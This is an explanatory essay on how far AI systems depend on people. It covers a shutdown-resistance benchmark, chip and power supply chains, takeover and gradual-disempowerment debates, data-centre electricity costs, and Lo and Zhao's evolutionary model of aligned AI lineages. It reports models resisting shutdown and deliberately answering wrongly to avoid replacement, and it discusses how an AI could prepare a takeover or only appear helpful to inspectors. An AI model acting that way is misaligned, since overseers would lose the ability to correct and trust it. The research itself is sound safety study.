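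Damasio has since received a US patent for a related idea. According to USC Dornsife, undesired actions would upset the machine's internal balance and good actions would stabilise it. This requires more than making the machine vulnerable, because someone must also decide which actions count as good and connect them to its balance, just as Yoshida and Man had to connect the partner's hunger to the possessor's.

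Masumori and Ikegami suggest relying instead on an environment in which AI agents gain resources and support by acting in line with society's values. The agents' need to survive would then give them an incentive to cooperate, but it would last only while they could not get those resources without people's approval.

Vulnerability also gives a machine a reason to protect itself at the expense of others. In Yoshida and Man's experiment, the possessor whose state was not coupled to its partner's could satisfy its own needs, but it let its partner starve. If a designer gave a machine a need to survive but too weak a stake in people's welfare, it could have more reason to harm them than a machine with no needs. It might also resist being switched off.

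In tests, some current language models resist being switched off. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 142 scenarios in which a simulated person left the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or hand its work to a replacement. The agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4 per cent of episodes, from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since the team designed the scenarios to put agents under pressure, these figures don't show how often agents resist in ordinary use.

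The agents' behaviour depended on what they stood to lose. In the scenarios used to compare pressures, agents resisted and blocked the requested outcome in 24 per cent of episodes when they faced permanent deletion, but in 12 per cent when they faced only restrictions. In another test, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence.

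But much of this behaviour did not protect the agent. Agents resisted in 64 per cent of episodes when a cost cut threatened an ordinary software tool, compared with 51 per cent when it threatened the agent itself. A coding agent resisted deleting itself and its memory in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. An agent can therefore resist shutdown to protect its work or the people who rely on it, even if nobody has given it a need to survive.

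Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing what an agent stands to lose, for example by restricting it instead of deleting it. Building machines to be vulnerable would give them more to lose, and the experiments with coupled agents do not suggest that a machine must be vulnerable before designers can give it a stake in someone else's welfare.

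## What AI systems need today and who supplies it

A language model stops working if the power plants shut down, and running more copies of it requires more chips, whatever goals its makers have given it.

### From an answer back to the mine

When someone asks a chatbot to plan a holiday, the question travels through fibre-optic cables to a data centre, where a model answers it using GPUs, the specialised chips that do most of the calculations in AI. Software assigns the work to GPUs and moves it to others when some fail. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected faults had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs 419 times in 54 days. Software handled nearly all of these faults, and only three required significant intervention by staff.

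But somebody still has to replace broken GPUs. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused about 220 of Meta's interruptions. If each of these had destroyed a GPU, which surely overstates the damage, the cluster would have lost about 9 per cent of its GPUs a year without repairs. AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years.

The GPUs would also need power all that time. Software adjusts the output of power plants every few seconds, but people run the control rooms, deliver fuel and repair lines. Nobody has tested how long a large grid would run unattended. Nuclear reactors in the United States run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, but they shut down automatically if they lose their connection to the grid, and people have to restart them. When the grid fails, a data centre's batteries last for minutes and its diesel generators usually last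 for one to three days.

AI systems also need cooling. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator can give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. Pumps carry this heat away automatically, but people treat the water, clear the filters and fix leaks.

Replacing the GPUs is harder than keeping them cool. In a modern chip factory, overhead vehicles carry silicon wafers between machines, while people maintain the machines and diagnose faults. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how much of this work AI could take over. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity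 might need decades to restart the factories, because nobody has written down many of the details, such as the settings that keep a particular machine from causing trouble.

| Input | What machines do | What people still do | How long it might last without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Balance supply and demand | Run control rooms, deliver fuel, repair lines | Hours to weeks in most places |
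| Backup power | Switch on when the grid fails | Deliver diesel, service engines | One to three days |
| Cooling | Run pumps and fans | Treat water, clear filters, fix leaks | Weeks to months if power continues |
| Servers | Detect faults and move work | Replace broken parts | Years, with fewer working each year |
| GPUs and memory | Move wafers, carry out most production steps | Maintain tools, solve faults, supply chemicals | Production stops within days; existing GPUs last five to seven years |
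| Buildings | Help with design, make some parts | Do nearly all the construction | Existing buildings last decades |
| Mining | Drive trucks and drills at some large mines | Blast rock, maintain equipment, do awkward jobs | Most output stops within days; stockpiles remain |
| Transport | Drive taxis in some cities, steer ships at sea | Drive most lorries, crew ships, load and unload | Days |

The GPU lifespan comes from a published estimate by AI Impacts. The other times are rough inferences from how such equipment normally runs. The service stops when any essential input fails, so a GPU with five good years left is useless without power.

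An AI system's independence is the share of its full output or reproduction that it could sustain without any human contribution. If people stopped working tomorrow, AI output might continue almost as normal for hours or days before collapsing. But factories would stop making new chips almost immediately, so AI systems' independence in reproduction is close to zero today.

Even with people at work, some inputs are hard to get. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use, to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up. Truthdig's *$9 Trillion Collapse Machine* reports that an Iranian drone attack interrupted supplies of helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers, and did damage that will take years to repair fully.

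### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that if this happened in a society like ours, the AI would probably doom itself too, because it would have killed the people who run the grid and make its chips. An AI with long-term goals would first have to make sure that it could do this work itself, and it could be sure only by trying.

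People still do essential work at every step, as this argument assumes. But the AI would not have to keep all of today's industry going. It would inherit millions of GPUs, along with spare parts and solar panels, and a roof of solar panels and some batteries can power a GPU. If it had capable robots, it might have several years to learn how to make chips. One reader objected that the AI Impacts post exaggerates the obstacles because it includes no attempt to solve them from the AI's position. But an AI that relied on learning in time would still be taking the gamble the post describes.

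The premise that practising would expose the AI is weaker. AI Impacts argues that people could detect an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they could detect it lying about its goals. That is probably true, but they might not object. Companies want to automate chip factories and power plants because they expect to profit, so an AI could practise openly on equipment its owners pay for.

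The AI could also force or persuade some people to keep working. AI Impacts considers this difficult because the AI would need so many specialists in so many countries. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She points out that if automation reduced that number to a few thousand, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could become very important to an AI trying to take over.

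AI Impacts also concedes that the argument doesn't apply to an AI without long-term goals, although such an AI would have less reason to seize resources. For an AI that does plan ahead, dependence on today's supply chain is a good reason not to kill everyone yet, but it isn't a reason to treat people well. American farmers in 1910 needed horses and took care to keep them alive, but they also decided which to breed and which to slaughter.

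### Tens of millions of workers

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems and machinery that could keep making more copies of the AI indefinitely if every human died. In January 2026 she thought such a population was more likely than not to exist within ten years, and that it was possible within five. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

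Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra believes humanoid robots are of little use today mostly because their control software isn't good enough, and she expects it to improve quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind ours. Human hands have a dense sense of touch, and a human body can work for decades, healing its own cuts. In his experience, machines spread through the physical world slowly even when they work. He once saw small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university and expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company had grown, but its robots still weren't everywhere.

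Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. After ten years they will have made about 10 million, half of them in the last year. If the robots are durable and as capable as people, their number approaches the tens of millions of workers that Cotra thinks AI needs. But if each robot lasts only a week, fewer than 100,000 will be working at any time in the tenth year. A steep rise in production could therefore be weak evidence of independence unless the robots also last longer or other robots can repair them cheaply.

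Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, with a person to do the rest. For example, a robot bolted to the floor can assemble parts that a person puts beside it. People would stay essential for a long time, because the work left to them is spread across many places. If a robot can't do one job at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at the mine to do it.

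Cotra argues that AI can acquire unwritten knowledge because companies will train it on profitable factory jobs and more capable systems will learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks AI might design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which would bypass much of the present supply chain. Lee doubts that even very capable AI would get this far within a few years. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how many people could stop working without affecting the AI, a count that would be better evidence than either forecast.

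In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) listed 21 technologies that a self-sustaining AI system would need, from self-repair to running chip factories. He had several language models rate how hard each would be and concluded that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century at the current level of technology, but much less with human help. Those ratings reflect what the models learned from their training text, so they are weak evidence about engineering.

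Yamakawa also writes that as long as AI cannot maintain itself, people can bargain with it by offering physical work, and that they might deliberately delay its self-sufficiency to keep this leverage. He warns that an AI meant to preserve itself could treat the delay as a hostile act. If so, the same delay that gives people leverage could also give the AI a reason to work against them.

### Electricity, water and household bills

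| Needed by both people and AI | Needed only by people | Needed only by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, fresh water, land, a working grid | Food, breathable air | Advanced chips |

People also use chips, but they can survive without the advanced ones that run large AI models. AI can compete with people for the land and water used to produce food, even though it does not need food itself, so different needs do not rule out conflict over the resources that supply them. Landry's longer-term worry is that machines would also change the Earth to suit themselves.

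Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity. The IEA estimates that they used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.7 per cent of the world total of 28,600 given in its *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Their use rose 17 per cent from 2024, and the IEA expects it to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. The load is concentrated, however. Data centres contributed around half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

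A data centre's extra demand can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $900 million a year and its customers use 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh), so each MWh must cover $90 of these costs. A new data centre then uses another 2 million MWh a year. If the grid has capacity to spare, the fixed costs fall to $75 per MWh. If it has to build power plants and lines that add $300 million a year, the fixed costs rise to $100 per MWh.

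Until recently, the first effect seems to have been stronger in most of the United States. EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026) found that a doubling of data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by roughly 4 per cent between 2015 and 2024. The researchers used statistical methods to account for the possibility that companies build where power is already cheap. They caution that future supply shortages could reverse the effect. Wiser, Barbose and colleagues (2026) found that average retail prices, adjusted for inflation, were only 3 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2019. But E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average price increase after a county got its first data centre.

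The clearest exception is PJM, the grid that supplies all or part of 13 eastern states. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $29.4 billion, or 46 per cent, of the charges from the last four auctions to data centres. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power cost $114.50 per MWh, and Monitoring Analytics calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without data centres' effect on these charges. For a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, the difference is about $10 a month if its supplier passes on the full amount.

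Some reports attribute more of the increase to AI than these figures support. The 76% in Energy Connects' *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) is the rise in PJM's wholesale cost between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. The 2026 quarter included a January in which power averaged $191 per MWh, more than twice the cost in March. Over the first half of 2026, the cost was $38 per MWh higher than a year earlier, and data centres' effect on the auctions accounts for at most $11 of this. Data centres may have added more by raising the price of the electricity itself, which the calculation leaves out (Utility Dive, 2026).

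Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of the cost of PJM's December 2025 auction came from data centres that companies had not yet built. PJM's households and data centres share a power supply that is also running short of reserves. The auction for 2026/27 fell about 210 megawatts short of PJM's target, and the next one about 6,520 megawatts short, according to Utility Dive's report on the monitor's findings. The second gap is about the output of six large nuclear reactors.

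The industry publishes little about how much water data centres use, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), so estimates for 2025 and 2026 are uncertain. A 2024 report to the US Congress estimated that American data centres used about 66 billion litres on site in 2023. Public water systems in the United States supply more than twice that amount every day, but a large data centre can still strain a small town's supply in a dry summer. Operators can save water by cooling their servers with closed systems, though these usually use more electricity.

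When a data centre raises a family's electricity bill, the company that runs it has outbid the family for power, and its customers and shareholders, who may include the family's neighbours, benefit. Describing all this as competition between people and AI leaves out who owns the machines. The remedies are also familiar from disputes among people. Monitoring Analytics wants data centres to buy their reserve capacity in a separate auction, so that other customers do not pay for it. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026) reports that state regulators have begun to impose fees on technology companies, and that federal regulators have ordered PJM to write rules that make developers pay their share.

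Companies are also building their own power plants. The IEA expects gas plants at data centres to supply around 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. These plants reduce demand on the grid, but they take gas and turbines that other power stations could have used. AI that runs on them still depends on people to drill for the gas and service the turbines.

### An economy without workers or customers

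Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who founded a health technology company, has argued that if robots did all the work, an economy could do without human customers too. A mine can sell ore to a smelter, the smelter can sell metal to a robot factory, and the factory can sell robots to the mine. If machines run all of these businesses, as well as the power plants and transport they rely on, each business has suppliers and customers, none of them human. Critch and others have tried to identify the smallest set of industries that could keep going like this.

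In 2024 Critch estimated that humanity had about a 15 per cent chance of surviving the development of AI. He saw a 35 per cent chance that humanity would die out after losing control of one of the first very capable systems, and a 50 per cent chance that it would die out through a slower process he calls industrial dehumanisation. In that process, people gradually hand the economy over to machines, and pollution, war or a shortage of resources then kills the last of them, probably between 2040 and 2050. Critch based these estimates on personal judgement, informed by years of study and forecasting practice, rather than on a model of the economy.

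Most people would presumably object to this process before it killed them. Critch expects 1 to 10 per cent of people to accept machines as humanity's successors, and to gain power by helping the machine economy grow. He has talked to hundreds of colleagues in AI, and thinks that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, hold such views. This is one person's impression, and it is weak evidence of how much power such people would have.

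Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. A hospital company loses its customers if people die, so it has a commercial interest in laws that keep them alive. Critch hopes these industries can gain enough from AI in the next few years to defend human interests politically. He chose healthcare for his own company.

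Several readers doubted that this would work. One asked how people could keep laws in their favour without economic, political or military power. Critch agreed that they couldn't, and said the human industries were meant to preserve some of that power. Another reader expected industries run by AI to take all the resources, leaving none for healthcare even if AI never automated it. Critch replied that AI might well run the hospitals too, since his concern is whom an industry serves. This doesn't answer the objection about resources, because a hospital needs electricity and land, and a growing machine economy could outbid it for both.

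Another objection was that control of the economy would matter little if AI advanced as fast as Critch expects, because a very capable AI could kill everyone before any gradual process finished. Critch replied that his 50 per cent estimate covers only the cases in which people avoid that outcome. Another reader pointed out that most wealth and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. The harder problem would then be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on how to stop it.

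The history of farm horses gives another reason for doubt. Breeders, harness makers and feed dealers also had a commercial interest in keeping horses at work. In 1919 supporters of this trade founded the Horse Association of America, which campaigned against tractors and lorries for years. The number of horses kept falling because the trade depended on farmers for its income, and farmers could buy tractors instead. Unlike horses, patients can pay for their own care, but only while they have wages, savings or a government that pays for them. Critch's proposal therefore depends on people having an income from somewhere else.

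### What governments need from their citizens

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that governments and economies have served people partly because they relied on human labour. They call the loss of this protection gradual disempowerment. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so one that lets its population starve weakens itself. In terms of the stake rule, the government gets part of the benefit back when its citizens prosper. It gets back much less if machines do the work and earn the money it taxes.

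Oil-rich countries are a partial test, since a government that can live on oil revenue needs its citizens' taxes less. Many such governments are undemocratic. But Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and still is, so institutions can outlast the incentives that helped create them. Norway's government still relies on Norwegians to serve as officials, police and soldiers, though, and Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a future in which machines could replace them too.

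The argument also covers culture. Beliefs that made people stop working or having children used to weaken the groups that adopted them. Once machines keep a society running, such beliefs could spread without this check, and AI could produce much of what people read and watch. Each loss of influence could make the next one easier. For example, people who earn less have less say in politics, and a government that listens to them less may do less to protect their incomes.

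In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that this explains how most people might lose power, but not how everyone would. If nobody earns wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and the owners are people. As long as their AI systems do what they want, the heads of governments and AI companies have a strong incentive to stay in charge, and their AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power even though AI does what people want is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

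If Davidson is right, the danger for most people comes from other people. That is little comfort to anyone without capital, because the Highland landlords who evicted their tenants were also people, and they owned the land.

Kulveit replied that owning something is useful only while the state enforces property rights, and that formal power can become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how much they collect or how they spend it. Another reader pointed out that British kings lost their power openly. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne in 1688. On this reading, the comparison fits an open seizure of power by AI better than a gradual loss of human power.

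Davidson asked why property rights would matter more than they do now, since people already rely on them completely. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that wages limit the damage from losing property. Someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might. People who lived entirely on investments or state payments would be in the pensioner's position. This is a good reason to think that the end of human labour would make people more vulnerable, even if they were richer at first, though it doesn't show that anyone would take their property.

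Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for a different omission. He says they describe only feedbacks that make the problem worse, with society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise and resist once they believe such a future is coming, perhaps long before the technology exists. The IEA already reports growing local opposition to data centres, and the dispute over PJM's charges has produced new rules. Jedlička's historical examples show that resistance can change how a technology spreads, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is to succeed here.

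Today, workers who maintain a data centre or its power supply could stop the data centre by refusing to work. If machines took over that work, anyone who wanted to stop the data centre would have to rely on votes, courts and force.

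## A model of natural selection among AI systems that people repair

Four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, he predicted that machines would surpass people and keep them much as people keep horses and dogs. But he thought they would treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He wrote that if humanity died out, the machines would be at least as badly off as people would be without animals.

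Butler expected this protection to last only until machines developed "reproductive organs", which he considered a remote prospect. His standard of kindness was low, since his examples of well-treated animals included sheep that people raise for meat. He ended the letter by urging people to destroy every machine.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model. Lo and Zhao work at MIT, where Lo studies financial markets as evolving systems. Their model does not assume that AI systems think about people or want to survive. Systems whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common, and Lo and Zhao ask when these will be the systems that help people.

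### Lineages, failures and repairs

An AI instance in the model is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that inherit the same policy form a lineage, such as a family of language models. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao assume lasts three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

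In each cycle, an instance gains resources that it can use to create new instances. A self-directed instance uses them all to copy itself. An aligned instance diverts a share *c* of them to a service for people, such as public health work. Here, a lineage's alignment is the share of its instances that do this, whatever their goals.

Instances of one lineage often share hardware, data and trained weights, so a single fault can disable all of them. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. In each cycle of the model, a shared failure occurs with probability *p*. After such a failure, an instance leaves successors only if people or its lineage can restore it.

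People try to restore the aligned instances, but they make mistakes. They help an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is targeting accuracy, not the stake. When *s* is 0.5, people help both kinds equally often, and when it is 1, they help only aligned instances.

Because a failure hits the whole lineage at once, a lineage can benefit if its copies behave differently from each other. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simple example. In 80 per cent of generations, only copies that complete a task leave successors, and in the other 20 per cent, only copies that follow a rule of conduct do. A copy is most likely to leave successors if it always chooses the task, but a lineage whose copies all do so dies out in the first generation that requires the rule. The lineage grows fastest if 80 per cent of its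 copies choose the task and 20 per cent the rule, even though the average copy then succeeds 68 per cent of the time instead of 80.

### Why dependence alone is not enough

Suppose two AI lineages both depend entirely on people, and every instance of one lineage gives up a fifth of its resources to improve people's health. Healthier workers run the power plants and chip factories better, which benefits both lineages equally. Without this help, each lineage would have produced 100 new instances, but now the unhelpful one produces 130 and the helpful one 104. Both are better off, but the helpful lineage shrinks by a fifth relative to the other in every cycle. After ten cycles, its relative size is about a tenth of what it was.

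Lo and Zhao prove that this happens whenever people restore all instances alike. Selection then favours no alignment at all, however badly the lineages need people. Each lineage has a large stake in human welfare, but so do its rivals, and they get the same benefit without contributing to it, like the bacteria that use their neighbours' siderophores. Even if a single lineage had no rivals, any less helpful variant that arose within it would become more common.

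*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models people and AI in a stable, regulated mutualism. Its model has no lineages that compete to be copied, so the problem does not arise there.

Alignment can spread if people direct their help towards the lineages that provide it. One way is to reward aligned instances in normal times. Suppose the reward is worth a share *B* of what a self-directed instance normally earns, and people misdirect it as often as they misdirect repairs. Selection favours full alignment when

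*rB* ≥ *c*, where *r* = 2*s* − 1.

The quantity *r* is an aligned instance's chance of getting human help minus a self-directed instance's chance. Lo and Zhao point out that the condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's targeting in place of relatedness. If people target correctly 90 per cent of the time, *r* is 0.8. An aligned action that uses up a fifth of an instance's resources then makes up for the loss if the reward is at least a quarter of normal earnings.

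### Help as insurance

Selection can favour some alignment even if people offer no reward in normal times and only repair instances after a failure. Suppose a self-directed instance leaves 1.5 successors in a normal cycle, and an instance that people restore after a failure leaves one. Failures occur in one cycle in ten (*p* = 0.1), alignment uses a fifth of an instance's resources (*c* = 0.2), targeting accuracy is 0.9, and the lineages cannot repair themselves.

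| Share of instances that are aligned | Successors per instance, normal cycle | Successors per instance, after a failure | Long-run growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 14% |
| 0.39 | 1.38 | 0.41 | 23% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 17% |

The wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest in normal cycles but loses 90 per cent of its instances in every failure. The wholly aligned lineage loses few instances in a failure, but its protection slows its growth in every cycle. The lineage that mixes the two does best over time.

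Lo and Zhao's formula gives the best mix. Let *hH* be the number of successors that human restoration gives an instance after a failure, and *hA* the number that the lineage can produce without people. Then

aligned share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*hA*/*hH*)/*r*.

If the result is below 0, the share is 0, and if it is above 1, the share is 1.

Lo and Zhao call the first term the hedge, meaning the value of alignment as insurance. It rises when failures are more common and falls when helping people takes more resources. The second term, leakage, reflects the help that people mistakenly give to self-directed instances. The third, substitution, reflects the fact that a lineage that can repair itself needs less of the help that alignment brings.

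| Self-repair compared with human repair (*hA*/*hH*) | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0 |

Alignment disappears once the lineage can do about a third as much repair as people can, long before it is independent. It can also disappear in a lineage that cannot repair itself, because with these values alignment persists only if targeting accuracy exceeds about 0.74. If people help the right instances only 70 per cent of the time, selection favours zero alignment even though the lineage would die out without them.

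More reliable AI makes both conditions harder to meet. If failures occur in only 2 per cent of cycles and alignment uses a tenth of an instance's resources, targeting accuracy must exceed about 0.86. Even with perfect targeting, alignment then disappears once self-repair reaches a fifth of human capacity. Engineers who prevent common failures would therefore also weaken this incentive for AI to help people.

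Payment in normal times can be much more effective than rescue. In the example with no self-repair, a reward worth a tenth of normal earnings would raise the aligned share from 0.39 to 0.73. In this model, people may therefore have more influence as the machines' customers than as their mechanics and midwives, the roles Butler gave them.

### Investing in self-repair

Lo and Zhao then let lineages spend some of their resources on learning to repair themselves. In the example, helping people uses 0.2 units of resources and brings an instance 0.8 extra successors after a failure, or four per unit. Selection favours helping people as long as a unit spent on self-repair brings fewer than four extra successors. Above four, it favours self-repair, and alignment falls straight to zero.

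The share of resources that the lineage gives up for insurance hardly changes at that threshold. Just below it, the lineage gives up about 7.8 per cent of its resources to help people. If self-repair brings five successors per unit, the lineage gives up 8.2 per cent for self-repair and nothing to help people. A gradual improvement in repair technology could therefore cause a sudden loss of help. Where self-repair uses no resources, alignment instead declines gradually as the capacity for self-repair grows.

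### Sharing a fixed amount of human help

AI lineages can also lose their incentive without getting any better at self-repair. If people can do only a fixed amount of restoration after a failure and the number of AI instances keeps growing, each instance gets less human help, so what it can do for itself matters more.

If a lineage in the example starts with self-repair equal to 5 per cent of the help people can offer each instance, and the AI population then grows about sevenfold, self-repair equals 34 per cent of the help people can now offer each instance, and alignment disappears.

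Once alignment disappears, whether it returns depends on whether AI can keep growing without people. With 1.5 successors per instance in normal cycles and failures in one cycle out of ten, AI can keep growing alone if self-repair gives each instance more than about 0.026 successors after a failure. At 0.05, the AI population eventually becomes so large that alignment disappears for good. At 0.02, the population cannot grow without limit, and failures may make it small enough for alignment to return. Even a small capacity for self-repair can therefore make AI permanently independent of people if it grows fast between failures.

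This result assumes that helping one instance leaves less help for the others. That is realistic for technicians and spare parts, but not for a software patch, which can repair a million copies as easily as one. Lo and Zhao use that assumption elsewhere in the paper.

### Who does the targeting?

Finding out which AI systems help people takes effort, but everyone may benefit from the result, including those who did none of the work. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who target their help at AI systems that help people and those who help AI at random, and assume that these habits are heritable. If both groups benefit equally from aligned AI, the extra effort puts the first group at a disadvantage, and it gradually dies out. Selection then no longer favors AI systems that help people.

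Targeting can survive if those who do it get more of the benefit, but only once enough people take part. In the example, careful people are right 90 per cent of the time and everyone else 50 per cent, and about 59 per cent of people must be careful before selection favours any alignment. The first people to take part would make the extra effort and get nothing back.

The free-rider problem is real, but inherited habits are an odd way to model it. People can change suppliers in a day, so careless choices could spread much faster than differences in birth rates would allow. People can also solve the problem in ways that natural selection cannot. For example, a government can tax everyone to pay for inspectors, as many do for food safety, so no individual gains by leaving inspection to others.

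### Enough help for people to survive

Selection can favour some alignment but too little to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow without AI, that aligned instances add to this growth and that self-directed ones reduce it:

human growth = growth without AI + AI influence × (aligned share × benefit − self-directed share × harm).

AI influence rises with the number of instances per person. Suppose the human population would grow by 2 per cent per generation without AI, and that the benefit and harm at full influence are each 20 percentage points. At full influence, the population can then keep growing only if the aligned share is above 0.45.

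In the example, a lineage whose self-repair equals 5 per cent of human capacity has an aligned share of 0.33. While AI has a quarter of its full influence, the human population still grows by about 0.3 per cent per generation. At full influence, the population shrinks by nearly 5 per cent per generation and approaches zero. If the benefit were 40 points instead of 20, the required share would be 0.30, and both populations would keep growing. People could therefore see no decline for a long time in either case, even though the outcomes would be opposite.

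Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values to see how often selection favoured enough alignment. With no self-repair, no rewards in normal times and no upper limit on AI's influence, the aligned share was high enough in 2.4 per cent of combinations. Adding a reward worth a fifth of normal earnings raised this to 36.4 per cent.

Lo and Zhao chose the ranges without data, so these percentages are not probabilities of survival. They have no record of failures that eliminated every instance people did not restore, so they cannot estimate how often such failures happen. Their main range was 0.1 to 5 per cent of cycles, which makes the 10 per cent in the worked example more favourable to people than anything in that range.

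### AI that cannot repair itself

People are protected in a different way if AI cannot repair itself. As the number of people falls, they can restore fewer AI instances, and each failure destroys more of the AI population. The remaining AI does less harm, and people begin to recover. Lo and Zhao prove that, under these assumptions, AI cannot drive human numbers to zero, even if it helps people too little for both populations to grow.

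In one simulation, the aligned share stayed at 0.20, below the 0.32 that people needed. The human population declined, the AI population collapsed after repeated failures, and people recovered. Once there were many people again, the AI population also began to grow. AI that could foresee this might, for the reason AI Impacts gives, refrain from killing everyone, but in the model people survive without that foresight.

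This protects humanity much better than it protects individual people, since the proof allows human numbers to fall very low before they recover. The proof also treats population as a quantity that can become arbitrarily small, whereas a real population dies out when the last few people do. It rules out a sudden catastrophe by assuming that AI can reduce human population growth by only a limited amount per generation.

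With enough self-repair, AI can keep growing while people decline, and the outcome depends on whether human numbers or AI influence grows faster early on. If human numbers grow at first, people can do more restoration, which increases alignment and leads to further human growth. If AI gains influence too quickly, both the number of people and alignment fall.

Lo and Zhao ran this race 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the timing of failures. Alignment reached the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of runs. Failures gave people time by slowing the growth of the AI they relied on. One successful run had five failures in the first human generation, while one unsuccessful run had only one.

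### What happens when restrictions end

People can also favour alignment by restricting AI that doesn't help them, for example by refusing to deploy it. Lo and Zhao model this as a cut in the number of copies that an instance can make. In one of their examples, where inspectors misjudge a tenth of instances, genuine help spreads only if the cut is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Self-direction remains more advantageous if the cut is smaller. A larger cut favours AI that merely appears helpful to inspectors, because they still restrict some genuinely helpful instances by mistake.

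The restrictions also require people who can judge AI without relying on it. Lo and Zhao assume that AI is more productive in normal times, so people who keep their independence gain only when AI fails. In another of their examples, independence reduces people's reproduction by 30 per cent, and the restrictions work only if at least 40 per cent of people are independent. If AI has a 0.2 per cent chance of failing in each cycle, and there are 50 cycles per human generation, selection favours independence in only about 32 per cent of people. Reliable AI would thus undermine people's ability to restrict it, as well as AI's incentive to help them.

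When the restrictions end, only the remaining human rewards and repairs favour alignment. If people help all instances alike, even a small loss of resources has a large effect. Over one human generation of 50 cycles, a lineage that gives up 5 per cent of its resources in each cycle falls to about 8 per cent of its former size relative to self-directed rivals.

If people still target their help fairly well, the decline can be much slower. In three simulations with 50 cycles per human generation, the average aligned share was at least 0.87 during the first generation after the restrictions ended, but it was declining toward 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. It typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to those levels, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years if each cycle lasts six months. People who checked the systems after 20 years could easily conclude that the alignment was permanent.

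Each lineage in the simulations keeps the same policy throughout, and the simulations contain no disposition in the psychological sense. Alignment declines because less helpful lineages outgrow more helpful ones. A trained tendency to help people could therefore become rare even if it remained intact in every system that had it.

### Copies that act together

Lo and Zhao assume that each instance chooses its action independently, so a lineage can contain a stable mixture. They find that if all its instances always act alike, the lineage can no longer spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none.

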